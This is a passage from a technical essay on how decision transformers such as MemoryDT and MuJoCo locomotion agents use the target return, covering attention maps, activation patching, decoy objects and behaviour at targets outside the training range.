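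Suppose, for illustration, that the agent succeeded in 95% of its 8,000 episodes at temperature 1 and in 30% of its 16,000 episodes at temperature 5. It would have failed 400 times at temperature 1 and 11,200 times at temperature 5, so the temperature-5 episodes would make up 97% of those with a return of 0, compared with 39% of the successful ones. A network trained to predict actions from this data would probably respond to a target return of 0 partly by imitating the noise in the temperature-5 episodes.

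Bloom describes this as information "leakage" about which agent the model is simulating, and notes that the clue is imperfect because the noisier agent sometimes succeeds. A commenter asked how the return differs from any other input token. Bloom replied that it is unusually predictive because it comes from a label that can be added only after the episode ends.

Noise could explain the wider spread of probabilities, but it cannot explain why the agent goes to the wrong object. Dividing the logits by 5 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so if the original agent prefers the matching object, the noisier one still prefers it slightly. A model that had only identified the noisier agent would therefore choose the correct object slightly more often than the wrong one. MemoryDT usually chooses the wrong one at a target of 0, so it must be using the return as information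 about the outcome.

The history gives the model a further clue to which agent produced the episode. Bloom reports that after a user disturbs the usual route, the model starts to act like the noisier agent. Useless actions are a less reliable clue than they look, because PPO gave the original agent a small bonus for being unpredictable, which it learned to collect by adding actions that achieved nothing. To test whether the target return does more than hint at the agent's identity, one could discard episodes until both temperatures had the same mix of returns and then retrain the model. If a target of 0 still made the model's preferences more diffuse, the agent's identity could not be the reason.

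### What the first layer reads

Bloom published attention maps for head 0 in the first layer. At a target of 0.9, the observation tokens attend to the first view, the only one that shows the instruction. Action tokens attend to both the first view and earlier actions, which Bloom suspected might help the model work out which agent it is simulating. The return tokens do not attend to the first view. He then set every return token to 0 without changing the rest of the episode. The observation tokens still attended to the first view, but the later return and action tokens now attended to the return token at the seventh of the nine time steps.

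It makes sense that the observation tokens did not change, because the agent needs the instruction whether its target is success or failure. MemoryDT predicts each action from the latest observation token, so this head can move the instruction there in both cases.

Bloom had theories about the seventh return token but saved them for a later post. The architecture narrows down the possible causes. In the first layer, an action token contains only an action and a time step, so its attention query cannot depend on the target. Any change in its attention when the target changes must come from the return tokens it can attend to. Each of those contains the return multiplied by a fixed vector, plus a marker for the time step. All nine share the same return, so only their time markers differ. At a target of 0, the return term vanishes and LayerNorm scales up what remains, which is mostly the time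 marker. A head can then single out one return token much more easily. If this inference is right, the seventh token attracts attention because of its place in the sequence.

The map also doesn't show whether this shift affects the turn. The model chooses the turn at the latest observation token, where this head reads the first view at both targets. The return and action tokens could influence the choice only if another head in a later layer carried their contents to that observation token.

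### Patching the instruction and the return

For his patching experiments, Bloom used the version of the room that triggers the look-back. The key is on the left and the ball on the right, so a positive left-minus-right logit difference favours the key. He first changed the instruction from a key to a ball. Patching showed that information about the instruction moves directly from the first view to the latest observation token, which agrees with the attention map.

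Next he kept the key as the instruction and changed the target. His post labels the runs like this:

| Run | Instruction | Target return, as labelled | Left logit minus right logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | key | 0 | −0.066 |
| Instruction changed | ball | 0 | −8.275 |
| Target changed | key | 0.9 | −5.096 |

These labels conflict with Bloom's own account of the behaviour, in which the model is undecided at 0.9 and turns right at 0. They also don't fit the task, because an agent with a target of 0 would head firmly for the matching object in the second row, and an agent with a target of 0.9 would head firmly for the wrong object in the third.

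The post most likely has the two target labels the wrong way round, because swapping them makes all three rows consistent. The undecided run becomes the look-back at 0.9. With a ball as the instruction, the agent then goes right, to the matching ball, and with a target of 0 it goes right, to the wrong object. The probabilities also fit the swap. A difference of −5.096 makes right 163 times as likely as left, so if right has a probability of 88%, left has about 0.5%. The other five actions share the remaining 11% or so, which fits the diffuse preferences at a target of 0.

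On that reading, Bloom took activations from the undecided run at 0.9 and inserted them into the run at 0, where the model firmly preferred right. He measured how much of the gap each insertion closed:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the undecided run and "corrupted" is the run with the changed target. The output of the MLP in layer 1 closed 0.87 of the gap, which would move the logit difference from −5.096 to about −0.72. The output of the next MLP, in layer 2, closed none of it. (Bloom calls the first layer's attention head "L0H0", so layers 1 and 2 are probably the middle and last layers.)

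This pattern can arise without a mistake, though Bloom found it strange and wondered whether he had made one. Components only add to the residual stream, so the middle MLP's contribution can reach the logits without going through the last MLP. If the last MLP writes much the same vector at both targets, replacing its output will have almost no effect.

A more serious problem is that the clean run had almost no preference between left and right. Restoring it means removing a preference, and an inserted vector that merely disrupted the decision would also bring the difference close to zero. The figure of 0.87 therefore cannot show that the middle MLP carries the command. The reverse patch would be more convincing. If inserting the MLP's output from the run at 0 made the undecided agent turn firmly right, that output would have to contain specific information about the target.

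Another complication is that the agent sees the instruction in one view, but nine tokens contain the return. Four of these stand for time steps before the episode began, which the program fills in with the same value. Bloom changed all the return tokens together, because changing only one would have produced a sequence that never occurs in training. This keeps the input realistic but doesn't show which copy the decision depends on. If several heads read different copies, patching any one copy may hardly affect the turn, and a large effect will appear only where a later component combines what the heads read. Bloom saw signs of such a "collection" leading up to the MLP in layer 1.

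### A direction for the instruction

Bloom and Bailey got further with the instruction. MemoryDT's input layer learns a separate vector for each item in each square, such as "key at (2,6)", where the first number gives the column and the second the row, both starting from zero. The agent is always at (3,6), the middle of the bottom row. An observation token is the sum of the vectors for everything in view:

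observation = Σ v(item, square)

The network has no dedicated input for the instruction. From the starting position, the instruction appears at (2,6), next to the agent. It appears at (4,2) when the agent looks back from the split, and may appear at (0,5) if the agent turns too early. The network's design does not link these squares to one another.

During training, the vectors for a key in these squares came to point in similar directions, and the vectors for a ball came to point roughly the opposite way. Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of the square. They took this direction to be the network's encoding of the instruction. A second direction brought the total to 85%, but they could not find a clear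 meaning for it.

The network represents the two end objects in a less unified way, with one direction for their arrangement when the agent sees it from the start and another for the same arrangement seen from the end of the corridor. Bloom and Bailey saw only a hint of a shared direction and suspected that longer training might have produced one.

### Fooling the agent with decoys

If the direction encodes the instruction, objects in other squares should be able to imitate it. Bloom and Bailey left the real instruction in the first view and added two objects of the opposite kind, at (0,5) and (4,2). When the instruction was a key, they added two balls. No training episode contained such a view. If each key adds 1 along the direction and each ball subtracts 1, one added ball would cancel the real key, and two would leave a total of −1, the same as when the instruction is a ball.

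They tested the decoys in all four rooms at targets of 0 and 0.892. Each time, they let the agent walk to the split and compared the decoys' effect on the left-right logit difference with the effect of replacing the instruction. In most cases two decoys produced between 80% and 90% of the effect of a real replacement, and in the best case 92%. The decoys may have fallen short because they moved the observation a shorter distance along the direction than a real replacement did.

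The effect of a single decoy was less predictable. If the logit difference changed in proportion to the direction, one decoy should have had half the pair's effect. It did in about half the cases, but in some others it had almost no effect. The effect also depended on which of the two squares held the decoy. With a ball as the instruction, a ball on the left and a target of 0, a key at (0,5) alone produced 0.43 of the pair's effect, while a key at (4,2) alone produced 0.03.

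Bloom and Bailey then removed the decoys and set the strength of the direction themselves. The resulting curves looked much like those from the decoys, and they took this as a sign that the direction entirely explains the decoys' effect. The intervention shows that the direction controls the turn. It is less certain that the decoys work only through the direction, because the evidence for this is the similarity between two sets of curves. One could test it by adding the decoys while holding the direction at its original strength, and checking whether the agent's preference still changes.

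The decoys also worked on a second model, which had a different type of MLP but was trained on the same episodes. They sometimes affected it more than a real replacement did. The shared weakness suggests that the direction reflects something about the task and the data rather than an accident of one training run.

### How the return reverses the rule

These experiments varied the instruction at two fixed target returns, so they show how the return changes the model's use of the instruction. Let A be 1 if the instruction is a key and 0 if it is a ball. Let B be 1 if the ball is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The matching object is on the left when exactly one of A and B is 1, which is called "exclusive or", or XOR. The last two columns of the table give the turns that lead to success and to the wrong object.

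| Instruction | Left object | Right object | A | B | A XOR B | Turn at 0.892 | Turn at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | ball | key | 1 | 1 | 0 | right | left |
| Key | key | ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | left | right |
| Ball | ball | key | 0 | 1 | 1 | left | right |
| Ball | key | ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | left |

Bloom and Bailey found that MemoryDT mostly follows this table, turning by A XOR B at the high target and by its opposite at the low one. The exception is that at 0.892, when the end objects are in the arrangement they call "Key-Ball", reversing the instruction direction does not reverse the preferred turn. They left the explanation for later work.

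The look-back offers an explanation, assuming that "Key-Ball" means a key on the left and a ball on the right. When the instruction is a ball, the agent turns right toward the ball. When it is a key, the agent still narrowly prefers right, as the first move of a look-back. With the labels corrected, the logit difference in the patching runs is −8.275 for the ball and −0.066 for the key, so the instruction greatly changes the strength of the preference but not its direction. The agent that looks back still reaches the key, two actions later than necessary, so it breaks the XOR rule for one action but follows it over the whole episode.

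As in the one-layer agent, the return cannot work as a simple bias, because raising the target has to favour left in two of the rooms and right in the other two. In the earlier model, a single object directly ahead was enough to determine the return's effect. MemoryDT has to combine the return with a comparison between two things, the instruction and the arrangement of the end objects. The simplest formula for the difference between left and right that would do this is

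D(R) = s × g(R)

where s is +1 if the matching object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and g(R) is a function that is negative at a target of 0 and positive at 0.892.

If MemoryDT worked this way, all four rooms would share one switching threshold, the target at which g(R) crosses zero. Separate mechanisms for different rooms could give different thresholds. Bloom and Bailey saw hints of separate mechanisms. As they varied the instruction's strength, the logit difference followed an S-shaped curve in some cases and was closer to a straight line in others. But two targets are too few to locate a threshold, and their direct interventions changed the instruction, not the representation of the return.

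*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* mentions unpublished results relevant to intermediate targets, which suggest that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of the return. Bloom and Bailey do not say what the ranges are or which components detect them, so the claim is not yet established. The calibration curve gave no sign that the model distinguished quick successes from slow ones, but a network might separate such ranges internally without using them to control its speed.

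### Newer tools and designs

Bloom planned to check his ideas about MemoryDT with path patching, which changes only what one chosen component passes to another. *DT-Circuits* (2026), by Sadhumitha S., now provides this method for decision transformers, along with activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. A user can also disable individual heads or the connections between them and watch the agent play in MiniGrid. One stated aim is to measure how much the return tokens contribute to each action, but the documentation does not yet report any such measurements.

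Other work from 2026 changes how models learn to use the return, or where they receive it. Yang and Zhang penalise the model during training when a higher return leads to an action that a second network rates as worse. Their method makes the agent respond to its target in a more orderly way, but it does not identify which components produce that response.

Wang and colleagues argue that, in theory, only the latest return token matters, and they tested a decision transformer that cannot attend to the earlier ones. One of their tests was 2048, a puzzle game in which players merge numbered tiles. The agent earned 1 point for making a tile of 128 and nothing otherwise, so the return token stayed constant until the end, as it does in Memory. The blocked and standard versions both scored 0.93. The training data came from a mixture of a random agent and an expert, so here too a low return was a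 clue about who was playing. The result shows that a model can do without the repeated tokens, though a standard model such as MemoryDT may still use them. A blocked version of MemoryDT would be easier to study, because a researcher could change the one return token it attends to without leaving eight others that contradict it.

The same group removed the return from the sequence altogether in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In one design, the return modifies the observations before they enter the transformer. In another, the transformer processes only observations and actions, and the return modifies its output x afterwards. One way to do this is to normalise x and then rescale and shift it by amounts that depend on the return:

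γ(R) × normalised x + β(R)

Modifying the output worked best for simulated walking robots, while modifying the observations generally worked best on harder tasks with a robotic hand. For an agent like MemoryDT, modifying the output could be enough in principle. The transformer could work out which side the matching object is on, and a γ(R) that changed sign between the low and high targets would then reverse the turn. Training this design on the Memory task would test whether the return can be applied only after the agent has compared the objects.

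## How much attention locomotion agents pay to the return token

Joseph Bloom studied MemoryDT's attention maps for single episodes. Researchers who train decision transformers to control simulated robots have instead averaged attention over many steps and found that return tokens receive little of it. One later redesign forces the network to use the return, and another removes nearly all the return tokens. Both improved on the standard model, but neither improvement shows that low attention was the problem.

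The robots come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. They earn reward at every step, mostly for moving forward, so the return token keeps changing during an episode. The training data come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes that uses a scale where an expert scores 100. Its "medium" datasets record one policy that performs about a third as well as an expert. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the episodes an agent produced while learning to reach that level, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix equal amounts of medium and expert data.

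### An agent that overshoots its targets

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a standard decision transformer on Ant's medium-replay data and ran 100 episodes at each of several target returns. The return token fell in a nearly straight line and finished far below zero at every target. It would have ended at zero if the agent had earned exactly the target return, but the agent kept collecting reward at much the same rate after reaching the target.

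To find out why, Tanaka and colleagues looked at the network's first attention layer. They borrowed this method from *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which had included an attention map for Hopper with a faint column at every return token. Tanaka and colleagues took the attention weights from the current observation, where the model predicts the action, and averaged them over an episode. Most of the weight went to observation tokens and very little to returns.

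Their explanation is that a head that attends mostly to observations has little attention left for returns. Little information about the target return then gets through the first layer, so the later layers compute the action largely without it.

### Forcing the network to use the return

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer keeps returns in a separate sequence, where they do not compete with observations and actions for attention. Two components then feed the returns back into the model.

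The sequence-wise aligner is an additional attention layer in which observations and actions can attend only to return tokens. Its weights add up to 1 over the returns alone, so the network cannot ignore them in favour of something else. The layer produces a vector z for each observation or action vector x, and the network combines the two with a learned scaling factor λ that depends on both:

new x = x + (1 + λ) × z

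The step-wise aligner rescales and shifts the normalised observation or action vector after every sub-layer of the network. It does this using the return from the same time step, without attention.

Tanaka and colleagues tested seven target returns, evenly spaced between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of the returns in each dataset. The redesign had a lower average error than the standard model on all twelve robot datasets and all four Atari games. It reduced the error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on Atari. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these are probably a mistake, because they nearly match the shares of the error that remained, 55.4% and 34.5%.

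The reduction in error varied widely around these averages. On Ant's medium-replay data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this poor result to a very uneven spread of returns in the data, which rearranging the network cannot fix. The Atari average depends heavily on one game, Qbert, where the standard model's error was 184.1 with a standard error of 137. With Qbert excluded, the reduction in average error would be about 49%.

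They also removed parts of the redesign to see which ones mattered. The table gives the remaining error on the medium-replay data as a fraction of the standard model's error.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aligners | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Step-wise aligner only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sequence-wise aligner only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
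| Sequence-wise aligner only, without λ | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The bottom row tests their diagnosis most directly, because that version devotes a whole attention layer to the returns and changes little else. It removes only about 14% of the error on average, while the step-wise aligner alone removes about 60% without giving the returns any attention. With three training runs per version, small differences in the table are unreliable, but this one is large.

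How the network combines the return with the observation seems to matter more. Adding the return's vector z to the observation's vector x shifts x in a direction that depends mainly on the return. Multiplying them lets the return change how strongly each feature of the observation counts. Bloom's one-layer agent needed a similar interaction to avoid balls but enter the goal at a high target return. A later MLP could in principle produce the same interaction from a sum, but this may be harder to learn during training.

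The results are less clear in Atari, where the plain attention layer removed 74% of the error on Qbert and between 14% and 28% on the other three games. Used alone, the sequence-wise aligner did at least as well as the step-wise one in every game. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the sequence-wise aligner helps in Atari because rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them.

Yang and Zhang later retested the redesign on nine robot datasets and found a smaller benefit. They used at least 32 targets per dataset and measured the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. The error averaged 21.4 for the standard model and 18.6 for the redesign. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the redesign did much worse than the standard model, with an error of 50.2 against 30.9. Each robot's three datasets shared the same range of targets, up to 12,135 points for HalfCheetah,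 so many targets were well above what a medium-level policy earns. The redesign may therefore help mostly with targets that are common in the training data.

Their own method provides stronger evidence that low attention is not the only cause. It penalises the network during training when a higher return leads to a worse action. When they applied this penalty to a standard decision transformer, without the convolution they normally add, the average error was about 12.8. Ordinary attention can therefore transmit the target much better than it usually does if the training objective encourages the network to use it.

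### Why only the latest return should matter

Tanaka and colleagues gave the network a separate route to the whole list of returns. Wang and colleagues argue that it needs only the last entry. Since successive returns differ by a reward the agent has already received, the list is equivalent to the latest return plus the past rewards:

{R(t−k+1), …, R(t)} ⇔ {R(t), r(t−k+1), …, r(t−1)}

The next step is to show that past rewards are unnecessary. In many tasks an agent cannot see the full state of its environment, so it has to keep a belief b, a probability for each possible state s. After it takes action a and receives observation o, it updates the belief for each possible new state s′:

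b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum predicts where the environment has gone, and the first factor corrects the prediction using what the agent observes. No reward appears in the formula. A standard result in decision theory is that the belief contains everything from the past that an optimal agent needs. The past rewards then add nothing, and the policy can be reduced to

P(a | latest return, past observations, past actions)

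The earlier *Towards Flexible Inference in Sequential Decision Problems via Bidirectional Transformers* (2022) also reduced the list to a single return token, but kept the first one. The reasoning was that the model could compute the later returns if necessary. The two choices are equivalent if the observations and actions reveal the rewards.

The derivation assumes that rewards add no information about the state beyond what the observations and actions provide, and that the model's context is long enough to determine the belief. Both assumptions are reasonable for these robots, whose current joint positions and velocities nearly determine the state. The first fails when two situations look the same but give different rewards, because the agent can then use the reward to tell which situation it was in. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that rewards can also help a network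 learn to distinguish states that look almost alike, but they would put the reward inside the observation instead of giving it its own token.

A further assumption concerns what the model is trying to predict. The belief is enough for choosing the best action, but a decision transformer learns to predict what the recorded agent did. If several agents produced the data, the prediction also depends on which of them is playing:

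P(a | history, R) = Σₖ P(agent k | history, R) × P(a | history, R, agent k)

Past rewards matter here if they help identify the agent. Suppose half the recorded episodes come from an expert and half from a novice. In each round, the player pulls one of two identical levers, only one of which gives a reward. A light shows which one, but the transformer's observations don't include the light. The expert can see it, and the novice guesses. The rewarded lever changes at random, so both players pull left about half the time, and their observations and actions look the same. After three rewards in a row, there is an 89% chance that the player is the expert. If the two players behave differently in the next room, those rewards help predict the next action unless the latest return already identifies the player.

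Past rewards would also matter if the recorded agent adjusted its behaviour to them within an episode. Neither case is likely to matter much for the robots. HalfCheetah's reward, for instance, is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and both can largely be inferred from the observations and actions. Even so, past rewards may give a small network a convenient summary of how well the agent is performing.

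### Removing the earlier returns

Wang and colleagues tested the argument with two models. The "blocked" model, which they also tried on 2048, cannot attend to the earlier returns. The Decoupled Decision Transformer removes all returns from the sequence and rescales and shifts the transformer's output using only the latest return. The table gives the models' D4RL scores.

| Dataset | Standard | Blocked | Decoupled |
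|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
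| Average | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

The blocked model's results support the derivation, since hiding the earlier returns barely changed the scores. They give little support to a second claim by Wang and colleagues, that the redundant returns harm the standard model. If the returns did harm it, hiding them should have raised the average score by more than the observed 0.4 points.

The decoupled model's larger gain must therefore come mostly from something else it changes. Nearly half of that gain comes from Hopper's medium data, where two other designs also do far better than the standard model. Kim and colleagues' network, which replaces attention with convolution (a fixed weighted sum over the six most recent tokens), scored 92.5 there with every return token still in the sequence. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which has access to all the returns in its context, scored 93.7. Only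 the decoupled model removes earlier returns, but none of the three designs mixes returns with observations in an ordinary attention layer, and that may be the more important change.

Wang and colleagues prefer an explanation based on attention. They averaged attention over the first 1,000 steps of play for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The standard model's attention was scattered across its 30-step context, while the decoupled model's was concentrated on recent tokens. They consider concentration on recent tokens closer to ideal because the latest observation nearly determines the robot's state. They infer that the return tokens had interfered with the standard model's attention.

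But older actions can help a model infer which agent it is imitating. Kim and colleagues found that shortening the standard model's context from 20 steps to 2 lowered its average score from 77.0 to 72.5 on Hopper and from 73.4 to 71.6 on Walker2d. The average score on HalfCheetah fell only from 39.8 to 39.4. At least some of the scattered attention on Hopper and Walker2d was probably useful.

D4RL scores also differ from the errors Tanaka and colleagues report, because they measure how well a model performs when the user asks for a high return. A model that ignored its target and always performed well would score highly, so the decoupled model's results do not show whether it would produce a medium return on request.

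### From low attention to low influence

The Ant agent's flat response to its target return is good evidence that the target had little influence. The attention map is much weaker evidence, because it shows how a head weights each token but not what the token contributes to the head's output. Most decision transformers rescale their tokens to a standard size before attention, but a head's OV matrix can still stretch the direction that encodes the return. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to a return token, and raising the target changes that token's effect on a joint's force by 20 units before attention weighting. The force then changes by 1 unit. An observation token with 95% of the attention would produce the same change if its effect before weighting changed by about 1.05 units.

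Small contributions from individual return tokens can also add up. A 20-step context contains 20 returns, 20 observations and 19 actions. If each return received only 0.5% of the attention, together they would receive 10%. Raising the initial target by 100 points raises all 20 returns by 100, as long as the rewards so far stay the same.

Averaging over an episode also hides how attention varies between steps. A head that puts half its attention on return tokens in one step out of ten, and none in the rest, averages 5%. If those few steps determine whether the robot speeds up, the average greatly understates the target's role. In Bloom's one-layer agent, attention to the return changed with the object directly ahead, which an episode-wide average would have hidden.

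A first-layer map also misses return information that reaches the current observation in later layers. The current observation can attend to the returns directly in the second or third layer. Alternatively, an earlier observation or action token can attend to a return in the first layer, and a later head can copy the result to the current observation.

Two studies avoid these problems by changing the model's inputs or components. Kim and colleagues took models trained on Hopper's medium data and set every return token to zero during play. The standard decision transformer's score fell only slightly, while their convolutional network's fell by more than 40%. This supports the view that the standard model made little use of the return. But zero is also a command, for no further reward, and a small drop in score at one setting does not show how the model responds to other targets.

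In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) removed all the attention from trained models. Since the return can affect the action only through attention, these models could not respond to the target. The table shows their scores before and after the removal.

| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40.4 → 40.8 | 76.4 → 52.2 | 75.3 → 74.3 |
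| Expert | 89.9 → 90.1 | 108.8 → 68.8 | 109.4 → 109.8 |
| Medium-expert | 88.6 → 41.5 | 108.3 → 74.1 | 109.4 → 86.9 |

The HalfCheetah and Walker2d agents did not need attention when a single policy had produced the data. When the data came from two policies, removing attention lowered the HalfCheetah agent's score almost exactly to the level of the medium policy. Attention evidently supplied the information that made the agent imitate the expert. Removing attention cuts off both the return and the earlier observations and actions, so the information may have come from either or both. Blocking attention to the return tokens alone would separate these possibilities.

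### An experiment on the Ant agent

Activation patching could show how the target return influences the action in Tanaka and colleagues' Ant agent. A researcher would prepare two versions of a recorded history, one with a low target and one with a high one. The return tokens in the two versions should differ by the same amount at every timestep, as in Yang and Zhang's method, so that the implied rewards stay the same. Both targets should fall within the range of the training data. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of altered input can change which components appear to matter, and replacing the returns with zeros would be a poor choice here.

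The first measurement is the difference between the forces that the model produces for the two inputs. If there is almost none across many histories, the target has little influence at those moments, whatever the attention weights are. If there is a difference, the researcher can copy attention outputs at the current observation from the high-target run into the low-target run. Four combinations are needed:

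| Force | First-layer attention output | Later attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| y₀₀ | low target | low target |
| y₁₀ | high target | low target |
| y₀₁ | low target | high target |
| y₁₁ | high target | high target |

The two inputs differ only in their returns, so any difference in the first layer's output must come from the return tokens. If y₁₀ is close to y₁₁, a small attention weight is carrying a large effect. If y₀₁ is close to y₁₁, the target arrives mainly by later routes that the first-layer map cannot show. The two routes may also depend on each other, which the following quantity measures:

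y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why the researcher needs all four runs. Patching one component at a time lets later components recompute, so two different mechanisms can give nearly the same results. In 171 of 185 tests on three language models, the interaction they predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both components together. The interaction can still be small. For one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

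Patching would show where the target has its influence, but not whether low attention keeps that influence weak. The standard model that Yang and Zhang trained with their penalty could help test this, because it follows its targets much better without any change to its attention layers. Someone could compare its attention maps with those of a model trained on the same data without the penalty. If both models gave the returns equally little attention, Tanaka and colleagues' diagnosis would be wrong for those datasets. If the penalised model gave them much more, the next test would be to fix its attention weights at the ordinary model's values and see whether it still followed its target.

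## Target returns outside the training data

A user who wants the best possible play may set the target return higher than any in the training data. The Bayes formula is undefined for such a target because its numerator and denominator are both zero. The denominator, P(R | o), is the share of recorded episodes passing through state o that earned the return R, and no episode earned it. The network still produces an action, which depends on its architecture and the weights that training happened to produce.

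Chen and colleagues' original agents followed ordinary target returns closely on several tasks. The researchers also tried targets higher than the return of any episode in the training data. On the Atari game Seaquest, such a target still improved play, so the model could sometimes extrapolate.

A target return missing from the training data can fall between returns that the data include. Joseph Bloom's one-layer agent was trained on no returns between −1 and 0, but it was trained on returns on both sides of that gap. When the target is higher than the best return in the training data, only lower returns constrain the network.

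### A plateau and a collapse

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the decision transformer with RvS, the network without attention that Emmons and colleagues designed. Their version of RvS has two hidden layers. It sees only the current observation and the average reward it still has to earn per step, where H is the maximum length of an episode:

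ω(t) = R(t) / (H − t + 1)

Nguyen and colleagues trained a decision transformer and RvS on the three Walker2d datasets, then raised the target return above the highest return in the data. The decision transformer's achieved return levelled off on all three datasets. RvS's achieved return also remained stable on the medium and medium-expert data, but on the medium-replay data, where most episodes have low returns, it dropped quickly beyond a certain target. They concluded that both the data and the architecture affect how a model responds to targets outside its training data.

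Those curves show the effect in one run of each network. The same group's benchmark scores, averaged over ten training runs, are less uniform. Every agent in the benchmark had the expert's return as its target.

| Robot | Medium: RvS | Medium: decision transformer | Medium-replay: RvS | Medium-replay: decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 16.2 | 42.5 | −0.4 | 34.5 |
| Hopper | 56.6 | 59.9 | 87.7 | 56.4 |
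| Walker2d | 73.3 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 53.4 |

RvS's score clearly collapses on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d's medium-replay data the two networks tie, so when the target is the expert's return, RvS's score either has not yet fallen or has fallen from a higher peak to the decision transformer's level. On Hopper's medium-replay data RvS scores far higher, which shows that the decision transformer's plateau can be stable but low. With the medium-expert data included, RvS averages 80.4 on Hopper and Walker2d, and the decision transformer averages 72.7. The decision transformer's small overall lead, 66.7 to 64.6, comes entirely from HalfCheetah.

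The two networks also receive different inputs. The decision transformer receives the return still to be earned, while RvS receives that return divided by the number of steps left. Suppose the target is 5,000 points over 1,000 steps and the agent earns only 3 points per step. After 900 steps, the decision transformer's input has fallen to 2,300, a value it often saw in training. The input to RvS has risen from 5 to 23 points per step, and with ten steps left it reaches 203. When an agent falls behind an ambitious target, the input to RvS therefore moves further outside the training range as the episode goes on. *Waypoint Transformer* (Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) describes the original RvS as keeping the average fixed, which would prevent this. Because the inputs differ, comparing the two networks does not isolate the effect of attention.

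### Merging the return with the observation

Nguyen and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with DT-Concat. This model keeps the transformer and the ordinary return-to-go, but joins each time step's return and observation into a single token. Over ten training runs, its performance depended strongly on the target return and fell quickly as the target moved outside the training range.

They take this as confirmation of the hypothesis that when the return has its own token, the attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return and still predict a sensible action from the observations. DT-Concat and RvS cannot ignore the return because they receive it already mixed with the observation.

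The experiment is good evidence that the arrangement of the tokens matters. It does not show that the network pays less attention to the return when the target is unfamiliar, because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure attention. Training could not have taught the network to do this, since unfamiliar returns never occur in training. It could only have taught the network to rely little on any return token when the observations and earlier actions already predict the next action. The network would then be robust to extreme targets as a side effect of responding weakly to ordinary ones.

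DT-Concat also puts the return at the position where the model predicts the action, so the MLPs can use it without any attention head moving it there.

Merging the target and the observation into one token does not always make a model fragile. The Waypoint Transformer also merges them, but it gets its target from an additional network, which uses the current observation and the user's desired return to estimate the return still to come. On Hopper's medium-replay data, with a desired score of 95, it scored 88.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4 across five training runs. The standard decision transformer scored 43.3 with a standard deviation of 23.9. The additional network learned from recorded episodes, so its estimates probably stay close to returns that occurred with similar observations.

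But the Waypoint Transformer differs in other ways, such as leaving out past actions. Including them lowered its score on this dataset to 76.9. Badrinath and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to find a good desired return by trial and error.

### What a large number does to the return token

The architecture suggests another explanation for the plateau. What follows is a derivation, not a reported experiment. A linear layer turns the return R into the vector Ru + b, where u is fixed and b contains the layer's constant term and the marker for the time step. LayerNorm then subtracts the average of the vector's entries and rescales the result to a fixed length. Leaving out LayerNorm's learned adjustments, which do not affect the argument, the token becomes

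√d × (Rū + b̄) / ‖Rū + b̄‖ → √d × ū / ‖ū‖ as R grows

Here d is the number of entries, and the bars mean that the average has been subtracted. Because the length is fixed, only the vector's direction can change as the target grows, and that direction approaches a limit.

Suppose ū has length 1, b̄ has length 2, and the two are at right angles. The angle between the token and its limit is then arctan(2/R), which is 27° at R = 4, 14° at R = 8, 7° at R = 16 and 4° at R = 32. If the best training episode had a return of 8, any higher target could turn the token by at most another 14°. The network's output also approaches a limit, which gives a plateau even if attention does not ignore any token. The plateau is not guaranteed to be high, because training never tested the action at the limit.

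Extreme targets also make the time marker a negligible part of each return token, so return tokens from different steps become nearly identical. A head that uses the time marker to find the latest return would then have trouble finding it. In MemoryDT, a target of 0 has the opposite effect, leaving little in the token but the time marker.

Without LayerNorm, the score that determines attention to the return contains a term αR, which keeps growing with the target. If the return competes with one other token whose score is 0, and αR is the whole of its own score, its attention weight is

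A = 1 / (1 + e^(−αR))

The head then writes a vector proportional to A × R. The table shows two illustrative values of α.

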